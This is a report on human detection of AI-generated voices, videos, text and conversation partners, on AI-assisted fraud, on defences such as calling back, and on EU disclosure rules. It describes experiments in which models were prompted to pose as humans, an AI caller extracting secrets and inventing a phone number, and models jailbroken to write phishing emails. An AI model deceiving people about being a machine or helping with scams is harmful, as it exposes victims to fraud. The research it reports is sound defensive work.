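In Experiment 5, Groh and colleagues told 200 paid participants that they would see quotes, audio and video like those on social media. Each participant received ten of the Biden and Trump speeches from Experiment 3. Half the speeches were fabricated, using text-to-speech voices. After each speech, the researchers asked only what came to mind, and participants had to write at least 50 characters and spend at least 30 seconds. Three of the researchers read the answers independently. An answer counted as suspicious if at least two of them thought it expressed doubt that the speech was authentic.

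| Form | Suspicion of fabricated speeches | Suspicion of genuine speeches | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| Sound only | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| Silent video | 17.5% | 6.0% | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6.0% | 1.1 | +1.0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, and the rates for silent video come from the paper's statistical model. People leaned towards "genuine" far more strongly than in the tests where they were asked about fakes.

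When asked directly in the same team's Experiment 2, viewers caught 72% of the text-to-speech deepfakes and wrongly doubted 14% of the genuine presidential videos. Unprompted viewers doubted fewer videos of both kinds, as expected, because they had to think of the possibility themselves and find it worth writing down. But this reluctance doesn't explain the whole drop in detection. If the unprompted viewers had been as sensitive as those in Experiment 2, then at their false alarm rate of 6% they would have voiced suspicion of about 54% of the deepfakes. They did so for only 32%, so they either missed flaws they would have found if asked to look, or noticed them and wrote about the politics instead.

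People did poorly with sound, the form most relevant to phone calls. The rates for synthetic and genuine clips differed by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance if the four forms came up about equally often, since each rate would then rest on roughly 250 answers. When listeners in Experiment 3 had to choose between "real" and "fake" for the same kind of clip, they were right 65% of the time. Being able to hear some difference evidently did not lead many people to suggest, unprompted, that a clip was fake.

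Every participant also watched an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and 13.5% of the answers about it expressed no suspicion. Some of those people must have seen the change and written about something else, so this method can miss people who notice a fake. On the other hand, participants had at least half a minute to think about each speech, far longer than most people give to a post, and they knew they were taking part in research.

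Half the participants saw the obvious deepfake first and the rest saw it last. Averaged over the four forms, seeing it first raised suspicion of the fabricated speeches by 7.4 percentage points, from roughly 14% to 21%, and of the genuine ones by 6.3 points, from roughly 3% to 9%. A single reminder that deepfakes exist made people more suspicious, but there is no sign that it made them better at telling fabricated speeches from genuine ones.

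Suspicion of deepfakes also varied with age, from 43% among people in their thirties to 20% among those over 60. These rates are too high to be averages over all the fabricated speeches, so they probably include the obvious deepfake or cover only some of the forms. The paper gives no false alarm rates by age, and older participants may have been less inclined to comment rather than less able to notice.

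An experiment by Lovato and colleagues (2024), described by Groh and colleagues, helps to show whether people fail to notice a fake or notice it but don't mention it. Participants answered questions about how likeable a video was before saying whether the person in it was real. They were 51% accurate. In an earlier study, people who knew what to look for did significantly better than chance on videos from the same collection. The two studies may have used different clips, but the difference suggests that people who aren't looking for flaws often don't notice them.

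### Detecting a voice while doing something else

People who have not been warned are often busy too. Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction alone makes cloned voices harder to detect, in listeners who knew that some of the voices were fake. They cloned the voices of four television newsreaders with an open-source system and removed audible faults by hand. Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 36 heard about 15 seconds of each real voice, then judged 48 clips. During half the clips, they also watched digits change every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

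Accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. With 30 people, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of seven or eight points to a gain of three or four. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if distraction lowered accuracy by about eight points or more. The digit task was also undemanding, since only 11 of the 30 found listening easier without it, and six found it easier with it.

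The share of clones that listeners caught varied more when they were distracted, with the standard deviation rising from 17 to 24 percentage points. Distraction may harm some people and help others, but each person judged only about 12 clones in each condition, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points among equally skilled listeners.

The same volunteers then judged eight newsreader clips played over stock news footage, without the newsreader in view. Accuracy rose to 75%, and the researchers suggest that the pictures helped people concentrate. Practice may also have helped, because this part always came last and accuracy had already risen from 65% in the first block of clips to 68% in the second. The experiment gives no evidence that mild distraction ruins detection, but it did not test heavier distraction, such as driving or dealing with a supposed emergency,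 or listeners over 36.

### The Turing test

Conversation should make a machine easier to expose, because people can ask questions and follow up on odd answers. The standard test of this is the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The often-quoted pass mark of fooling 30% of judges after five minutes comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

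Modern versions of Turing's imitation game usually drop the man and woman and ask a judge which of two partners is human. The judge so knows that exactly one of them is a machine, which is a stronger warning than most people ever get. Such a test measures how well people can detect a machine when they are trying to. Someone who has no reason to suspect a machine will seldom ask the questions that might expose one.

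In the test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen mentioned earlier, judges had five minutes with both partners at once. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes this three-party format. Some of the language models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, while others had only basic instructions. The test also included ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

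| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |

Judges who could not tell the partners apart would choose the machine as the human 50% of the time. Judges chose Llama 3.1 with the persona at close to that rate and GPT-4.5 with the persona well above it, so GPT-4.5's judges, like the readers of ChatGPT's poems, must have noticed some difference and misread it.

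The persona roughly doubled the rate at which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human. Without it, people had recognized the model mostly by its helpful-assistant manner, which a few lines of instructions can change. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from people and advises more doubt about strangers online. GPT-5 also passed a version of the test, according to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026).

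Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue instead that it is premature to claim that a language model has passed the Turing test. They followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, and GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in Jones and Bergen's test. The disagreement may come as much from the models and their prompts as from the rules of the test.

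### A repeat in Finnish

The models that passed Jones and Bergen's test did so with American participants, in English, using a persona the researchers had written. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because it makes up less of the training data and its everyday form is quite unlike the written standard. In May 2026, 36 people each put questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers side by side. The researchers asked the model to write its own persona instructions, which were to use incomplete sentences, forget details, dodge some questions and avoid lists and constant friendliness.

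At the end, 17 judges identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided. The researchers count this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. A study this small can easily meet that criterion. Among the judges who decided, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

The judges also gave a reason after every question, and the reasons show where they went wrong. The last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with undecided answers counted as neither.

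| What the judge relied on | Questions | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Language and style | 58 | −35 points |
| Memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | +14 points |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | +29 points |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0 points |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −11 points |

Colloquial Finnish was the least reliable cue. Judges cited it as proof of a human author 23 times and were right twice, as the model had been instructed to write in that loose style. Style was a useful cue for Russell's experienced readers, but they were judging finished articles, most of which came from models that had not been instructed to hide their usual habits.

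Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked best, although with only 24 questions the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance. Personal questions helped a little. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear or the discipline of training convincingly. The content of a model's answers about lived experience may therefore be a better clue than their style, at least when the judge has had the same experience.

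A much larger study fits the general trend. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation.

### Conversation by voice

Speech systems also need a voice that suits the words and the moment. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud. Volunteers recorded conversations with them in a studio. In an online game, 397 people then listened to dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and judged whether the second speaker was human. The researchers had instructed many of the systems to play a role, such as the caller's mother or a taxi driver, and to hide that they were machines.

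| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 87% | 70% |
| Text-to-speech reading a prepared dialogue | 26% to 38% | 37% |
| Conversational systems | 7% to 31% | 10% to 23% |

Prepared dialogues read by text-to-speech software passed as human more often than most of the conversational systems did. The scripts were lightly edited human conversations or new ones written to include words like "um", so the systems were exposed by how they conversed as well as by their synthetic voices.

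Raters scored each dialogue on 18 qualities to find out where the systems fell short. The systems came close to people in logic, memory and pronunciation, and did worst in delivery and social behaviour. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely hesitated. Their voices conveyed less emotion than their words. The systems also agreed with people, apologised to them and thanked them too much. When a speaker mentioned a five-day trip to Korea, for instance, a system might call the plan "absolutely amazing".

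Text assistants also agree too much, but a persona can suppress this, as the Finnish instructions did. Flat or misplaced emotion in speech is harder to fix with instructions, because the system has to produce the right emotion in the sound. This may be why role-playing instructions helped text models much more than speech systems. However, the speech systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the game's results run only to September 2025.

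In a live call, timing might expose a machine as well. A speech system has to judge when the other person has finished, reply, and cope with interruptions. For *Human or Machine?*, the researchers evened out the pauses between speakers and discarded many human conversations with interruptions because the systems could not yet produce them. The low pass rates therefore come from a test that had largely removed two of the likeliest clues. The listeners also only overheard the conversations and could not ask questions themselves. In a real call, someone who hasn't been warned might still blame a long pause on a poor connection.

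There is little evidence from live conversations. In October 2026 the American company Tavus announced that its new video agent, Griffin-Lite, had passed a "video Turing test". According to *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻, 26 of 54 people (48%) took the agent for a real person after a one-minute video call, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. An improvement that large is unlikely to be chance. But the company was testing its own product, the calls were short, and with only 54 people the true rate could be from about 35% to 61%. Whether 48% counts as a pass also depends on how often people would take a real stranger for human in the same calls. In the recorded speech test, that figure was 70% to 87%.

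In a live version of Groh's Experiment 5, people would talk by phone to a person or a machine about an everyday matter. Before mentioning AI, researchers would ask them what they thought of the conversation. The answers would show how often unsuspecting callers notice a machine, and how often they suspect a real person of being one.

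## What does weak detection mean for fraud and impersonation?

Impersonation scams succeed partly because people can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one, but better detection alone would not stop them. In one experiment with AI phone calls, about half the participants gave away secret information, although most participants later said they had soon recognised the caller as an AI. The safest defences therefore involve checking the request through another channel, however convincing the caller sounds.

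### Judging a request under pressure

Participants in a listening test only have to decide whether a voice is synthetic, but someone who answers a call from a supposed boss or injured son has to decide what to do, usually at once. They think about whether the story makes sense and what will happen if they refuse, so the voice just has to be good enough not to distract them. Those who do suspect the voice is fake also need some confidence to say so to a chief executive or a crying relative.

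Bhatti and colleagues write that phone scammers have long used authority and urgency, and that a live call leaves little time to reflect. They also cite research by Tu and colleagues, who found that people often went along with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Detection experiments measure only whether people notice that something is wrong, which doesn't always lead them to refuse.

A scammer also doesn't need to fool most people. A voice clone that fooled one listener in 20 would do badly in a listening test, but a scammer who called 1,000 people with it could still fool 50.

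The same applies to phishing, in which a message tricks people into opening a link or giving away information. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment on AI-written phishing, points out that such a message must still fit the recipient's work and avoid details that look wrong. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people who rated 35 AI-written emails were less suspicious of those that seemed more personal (a correlation of −0.49) or had a more credible sender (−0.44).

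### Cases by video, phone and message

The best-known theft by video call took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the British engineering firm Arup made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million after a meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, the employee had first suspected that a message about a secret transaction was phishing, but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces on the call. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance from public footage. The fakes mostly gave instructions, so they did not have to keep up a conversation, which is where AI systems have been easiest to detect.

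Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which fraudsters used a cloned voice by phone to pose as the head of a UK energy company's parent firm and obtained $243,000.

A cloned voice is easier to pass off in a recorded call than in a live one, because listeners can't ask it questions. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice that urged them to save their vote for November. The call appeared to come from the phone number of a former state party chair. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of it. The political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

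People who impersonated US officials in 2025 often needed only a reply from their targets, and a short voicemail gives the listener very little speech to judge. The FBI issued public notices in May and December about impersonators of senior officials who sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, then tried to move the conversation to another platform or gain access to the target's accounts. In July, the *Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

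In February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze in the Netherlands. The story gave a reason for secrecy and haste, and it seemed to come from someone a prominent Italian would hesitate to question.

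The evidence of AI use is stronger in some of these cases than in others. The man who produced the Biden recording told reporters how he had made it. In the Italian case, the claim that the voice was cloned seems to be based mainly on how the caller sounded to the people who answered, and a good mimic could have sounded the same. The victims would have needed the same protection against a mimic as against a cloned voice.

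### What the loss figures count

Of three major sources of fraud statistics for 2025, only the FBI counts AI separately.

| Source | Reported losses in 2025 | Does it count AI? |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion from internet crime | Yes: $893 million |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | About $16 billion from fraud, including $3.5 billion from imposter scams | No |
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion from payment fraud | No |

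The FBI's figure comes from complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Earlier reports had no such count, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so the data don't yet show a trend. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it contains a reference to AI, even if nobody has examined a recording.

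This method can miss some cases and wrongly include others. Someone who never realises that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, and the FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Someone complaining about a worthless "AI trading" scheme could mention AI even if people did all the deceiving.

Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The scams that most resemble the cases above account for much less. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments, caused $3.05 billion in losses, of which $30 million, or 1%, was AI-related. Impersonation of government officials caused $798 million in losses, of which $7 million was AI-related.

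Those shares may be too low even as a measure of complaints that mention AI. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, compared with overall totals of 22,364 complaints and $893 million.

The FTC (2026) groups imposter scams by whom the criminal pretended to be. Reported losses to people posing as government officials rose from $789 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025, and losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an official who says reported losses are just a fraction of actual losses. The FTC also receives reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

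UK losses to several kinds of impersonation fraud have fallen. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which covers the banking industry, includes figures for scams in which victims send the money themselves. Losses to criminals posing as the police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025 to £55.5 million. They had peaked at £137.3 million in 2021. Losses to "CEO fraud", where the criminal poses as a senior manager, fell by 53% to £5.6 million. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings during payment for the fall in police and bank impersonation.

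Voice cloning became much better and cheaper over the same years without causing a general surge in UK impersonation losses, though it may have made those losses higher than they would otherwise have been. Criminals also seem to have moved to other methods. Investment scams cost UK victims £221.5 million in 2025, up 40%, and they don't require the criminal to sound like anyone the victim knows.

### Do people click on AI-written emails?

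In recent tests, AI-written phishing has done about as well as phishing written by human experts. In an early experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), researchers sent emails to 112 participants and recorded whether they clicked on a link. Click rates were 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails, 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% for emails that people designed with a set of expert rules.

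A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested messages tailored to each of 101 people.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

If the four groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. AI could be noticeably better or worse than the experts. However, *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

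In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to test 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three written by AI. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the study.

Twelve people (11%) clicked, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 18%. Five of the nine emails tested drew at least one click, according to Reuters' account, published by Carrier Management (2025). The click rate was much lower than in the 2024 experiment, but the two studies used different emails and different kinds of volunteers, so the difference doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. Heiding and Lermen also suspect that people who knew about an email study and then received several messages within a few days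 were more careful than usual. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more effective.

A click is also only the start of a fraud. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment.

### Do people give information to an AI caller?

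*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that detecting a machine doesn't protect people. "Vishing" is phishing by voice. The researchers asked 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three phone calls from an AI system, without telling them the caller was a machine. Two of the calls were harmless. In the third, the caller posed as a business partner or colleague and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the information was fictitious.

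Four groups of 60 people received increasingly strong instructions about secrecy.

| Instructions | Gave the information | Put the caller off | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 (77%) | 6 | 6 |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) | 11 | 25 |
| A video reminder to be careful, and news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 20 (33%) | 15 | 25 |

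The remaining seven calls ended in a software fault or a false answer. The middle two figures in the first column follow from the researchers' list of failed calls. People given a general rule mostly put the caller off, while many more of those given specific examples refused outright.

After learning that the callers were machines, 82% of participants (about 197 people) said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Only 116 people had kept the information secret, so at least 81 of the 124 who gave it away must have said they recognised an AI.

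Some of these 81 may have exaggerated, since it is easy to say afterwards that the voice was obviously a machine. Others may have noticed only in a later, harmless call. Many may have seen no reason to treat an AI caller as a criminal, because companies use automated callers too. This is another reason why whether the caller is a machine is the wrong question for a secretary to ask.

Participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to give the information, but the correlation was only about 0.2. More realistic voices might therefore raise the success rate. Shorter delays might too, since many participants noticed that the caller was slow to reply.

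The experiment may overstate how much people would disclose in real life. Participants weren't risking their own money or jobs, and because they were paid volunteers, they may have thought the researchers wanted them to act as helpful secretaries. But real scammers can call people who are frightened or half asleep, without showing them a warning video first.

### Why most calls that sound synthetic are genuine

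Suppose one call in 100 is synthetic and people judge calls as well as players did in the 2026 listening game, with a hit rate of 71.2% and a false alarm rate of 35.9%. They would judge 10,000 calls as follows.

| | Judged synthetic | Judged genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic calls | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 3,554 | 6,346 | 9,900 |
| All calls | 3,625 | 6,375 | 10,000 |

Only 71 (about 2%) of the 3,625 calls that people judged synthetic would actually be synthetic. Someone who hung up on every suspicious voice would cut off 50 genuine callers for each clone. A judgment of "synthetic" still doubles the probability that a call is synthetic, from 1% to 2%, while a judgment of "genuine" lowers it to about 0.5%.

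The request can change the probability that a call is synthetic far more than the sound of the voice can. Suppose a caller wants an urgent, secret transfer to a new account, and half of all such calls are synthetic. If the voice sounds synthetic, the probability rises to 66%. If it sounds genuine, the probability is still 31%, which is far too high to justify sending money. The listener should check the request in both cases, so their opinion of the voice hardly matters.

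Both base rates are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured what share of the calls people receive is synthetic. The listening game used the voices of strangers and public figures, and a parent or colleague might do better or worse with a voice they know. A synthetic call may also be legitimate, and many fraudulent calls come from people using their own voices.

### Calling back, and agreeing on a code word

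Someone who hangs up and calls a number they already have doesn't need to judge the voice. This also works against a human mimic. It avoids the false alarm problem because people can do it for every request for money without accusing anyone, and a genuine caller loses only a few minutes.

The number used to call back must come from the recipient's own records. Caller ID is unreliable, as the Biden robocall showed, and so is a number the caller supplies. When one participant asked Figueiredo and colleagues' AI caller for contact details, it invented a phone number. Calling back can also fail if criminals have taken over the number by deceiving the phone company, which is called SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025.

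Direct evidence that calling back works is limited. In the simulated calls, 48 of the 116 people who kept the secret did so by putting the caller off. For example, they offered to pass the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, and the AI system hung up. Delaying can therefore end an automated attempt without an argument, though a human scammer might have pressed harder. The experiment also didn't compare people trained to call back with people trained to listen for flaws, which would be the most useful test.

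Relatives or colleagues can agree in advance on a secret code word, as the FBI has recommended to families. A voice clone copies how someone sounds but not what they know, so a question about a shared memory works in the same way. In 2024, according to Bloomberg, a Ferrari executive took a call from a convincing imitation of the company's CEO, and the caller hung up when asked which book the CEO had recommended a few days before.

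Evidence for code words is mostly anecdotal. A frightened parent may forget to ask for the word, or may accept that an injured child can't remember it. The word also has to stay off social media and out of email, where criminals look for personal details. A code word makes sense as an addition to calling the relative back, especially when the relative's phone is supposedly lost or broken.

### A second person before the money goes

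Requiring a second person to approve payments helps because the scammer must also deceive someone who hasn't been under pressure on the phone, but that person has to check the request independently. In the Hong Kong theft, the several colleagues who seemed to be on the call with the employee were all fakes, so approval from one of them would have given no protection. Calling the real finance director might have stopped the theft.

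The usual advice isn't based on a controlled test of this rule with cloned voices, but banks provide some evidence about outside intervention in general. Under a UK scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff look for signs that a customer may be the victim of a scam and call the police. UK Finance says the scheme made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and stopped customers from losing £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, staff became concerned about two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come back for another £15,000. Police arrested two men waiting outside in a van.

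The industry estimated what victims would have lost without using a comparison group, and its figure does not separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. But the staff member would have the same advantage in an AI scam, because they see an unusual withdrawal and a nervous customer and never hear the voice that persuaded the customer.

Banks can also check automatically whether the name a customer enters matches the account receiving the money. UK Finance says this check and payment warnings can help when a criminal redirects money meant for someone else. They help much less with investment scams, because victims believe in the company they are paying and tend to ignore the warning. Businesses have particular reason to stop a payment early, since UK victims of CEO fraud got back 20% of their losses in 2025, compared with 80% for victims of police or bank impersonation.

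### Software that listens to the call

Software detectors can be much more accurate than people, but the same base-rate problem applies to them. Müller's detector was right 94.5% of the time in the 2026 listening game. If that accuracy applied equally to synthetic and genuine calls, the detector would flag about 95 of the 100 synthetic calls in the example above, along with about 545 genuine ones. About 15% of its warnings would be correct, which is far better than 2% but still not good enough for blocking calls automatically.

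A bank could use such a detector to choose which callers need further checks. Out of 10,000 calls, it would have to check about 640, compared with more than 3,600 if its staff judged the calls by listening. The figures would probably be worse in practice, because the detector did less well on speech from language models and a phone line can remove some of the traces it detects. Callers who pass should therefore still have to prove their identity before moving money.

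Heiding and Lermen point out that a malicious message can be identical to a legitimate one, and that criminals can test their messages against the same AI models that defenders use to detect suspicious writing. They favour cryptographic systems that confirm who sent a message, which would remove the need to judge its style. A criminal who has broken into the sender's account could still pass such a check.

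Other software analyses what callers say rather than how they sound. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a language model built to recognise the typical stages of a phone scam, which could in principle catch both human and synthetic callers. To test its alerts, the researchers showed three groups a simulated call from a supposed public prosecutor's office, and two of the groups received AI warnings. But all the participants knew beforehand that the call might be a scam. It is harder to convince people with an alert when they already believe the police are on the line and have been ordered not to hang up.

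## What do disclosure laws require of text, voice and video?

Disclosure laws generally have stricter requirements for synthetic voices and video than for text, although people are no better at recognising machine-written text. Under the European Union's AI Act, a publisher can leave an AI-written news article unlabelled if a person has checked it and someone takes responsibility for it. California's and India's main rules on synthetic content don't cover text. China requires labels on synthetic text, voices and video.

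### Notices, labels and marks

Lawmakers use "disclosure" and "transparency" for several duties, which reach different people.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a machine is present | The person in the conversation | A phone agent says at the start that it is an AI |
| Visible or audible label | Everyone who sees or hears the item | A podcast opens by saying that the presenter's voice is synthetic |
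| Machine-readable marking | Software that looks for it | A sound file carries an inaudible watermark |

These disclosure laws all concern whether a machine made something, not whether the named person is speaking or agreed to the message. The AI Act doesn't require a human mimic to disclose anything, but it does require a company to label a realistic avatar of its chief executive congratulating staff, presumably even if the chief executive approved every word.

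### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides transparency duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty with examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

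| Paragraph of Article 50 | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers of systems that interact with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 2 | Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing and minor changes |
| 3 | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to them | – |
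| 4, on deepfakes | Deployers | Label the deepfake visibly or audibly | A lighter label for evidently artistic or satirical work |
| 4, on text | Deployers who publish on matters of public interest | Say that AI generated or altered the text | Human review plus editorial responsibility |

Every paragraph also has an exception for legally authorised work against crime. Paragraph 5 requires that people receive clear information no later than when they first encounter the system or its output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

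Paragraph 1 covers chatbots, voice assistants, avatars and AI agents that exchange messages with people directly. A robocall in a cloned voice would fall under the deepfake rule instead, because a recorded message isn't an exchange. The disclosure duty also doesn't apply when an employee drafts a reply with AI, reviews it properly and sends it.

For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start. A tone or jingle alone isn't enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant". One notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Researchers who test whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human one are exempt from giving the notice if they use the system only for research.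 Without this exemption, many of the experiments described earlier couldn't be run in Europe.

Paragraph 2 sets the same marking rules for text, sound, images and video, and a provider of video with sound has to mark both. Providers must also make available a detector whose results people can read. Marks have to be reliable, survive common alterations and work with other companies' detectors, but only as far as technically feasible.

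That qualification matters most for text. Metadata is stored in the file, so it is lost when someone copies the words into an email. A watermark can survive copying if the software creates a statistical pattern by steering the model's choices between similar words. But a short text contains few such choices, and rewording removes many of them. The Commission exempts very short outputs such as captions, as well as source code, translations and grammar corrections. Summaries need marks, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

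Synthetic speech in a specific person's voice must also be marked, but the Commission exempts customised voices that only transform a disabled person's own input. Someone who has lost their speech can therefore talk through a clone of their old voice without each sentence having to be marked as artificial.

A phone call transmits a recording's sound but not its metadata. An inaudible watermark might survive the compression, but the person answering would need software that checked for it during the call. For marks, the guidelines take "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone who wants to verify an item uses the detector. A mark therefore doesn't help people who suspect nothing, and listeners seldom voice suspicion unless prompted.

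The AI Act defines deepfakes more broadly than this report does, covering realistic objects, places and events as well as people. The Commission extends this to things that could plausibly exist. The everyday scenes that Xue and colleagues made with Sora 2 and Veo 3 could therefore legally count as deepfakes if someone published them as real. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, because nobody would believe it.

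Whether audio needs a label again depends on whether it would mislead the audience. A podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters needs one, but an audiobook that uses a synthetic voice for a fictional character doesn't, as long as listeners aren't deceived about who is narrating. Deployers have to consider people who might be easier to mislead, such as children and older people, as well as the average listener. People must also be able to notice the label without any special tool, so deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

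A film or satirical sketch can carry its label in a way that doesn't spoil the work, but the ordinary rule applies if an item is both creative and informative.

**Published text.** The text rule is much narrower. It covers text that is available to the public, aims to inform, and deals with a matter of public interest such as politics, health or consumer safety. It does not cover private correspondence, novels or most advertising copy.

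Text covered by the rule needs no label if it meets two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must have examined its substance, or an editor with the power to reject it must have exercised control. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum and does not accept a spell-check or a quick sign-off. If AI makes substantial changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

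### Start dates and the code of practice

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed several of the Act's deadlines but left most of Article 50 unchanged. The law firm Cobalt reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one grace period, now over, which gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, lists a further delay to 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors work across different companies' systems. Content generated before August 2026 needs no label unless it is text first published after that date.

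The guidelines arrived late. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), officials approved their content on 20 July but would formally adopt them only once the translations were ready. The Commission now describes them as adopted on its official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

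Companies can also follow a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signing it makes compliance easier to demonstrate, and companies that don't sign can expect more questions from regulators. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes several layers of marking for providers, including digitally signed metadata. The law firm Slaughter and May says the code requires deployers to use an EU icon or an equivalent label where a visual label is possible, and a spoken disclaimer where it isn't.

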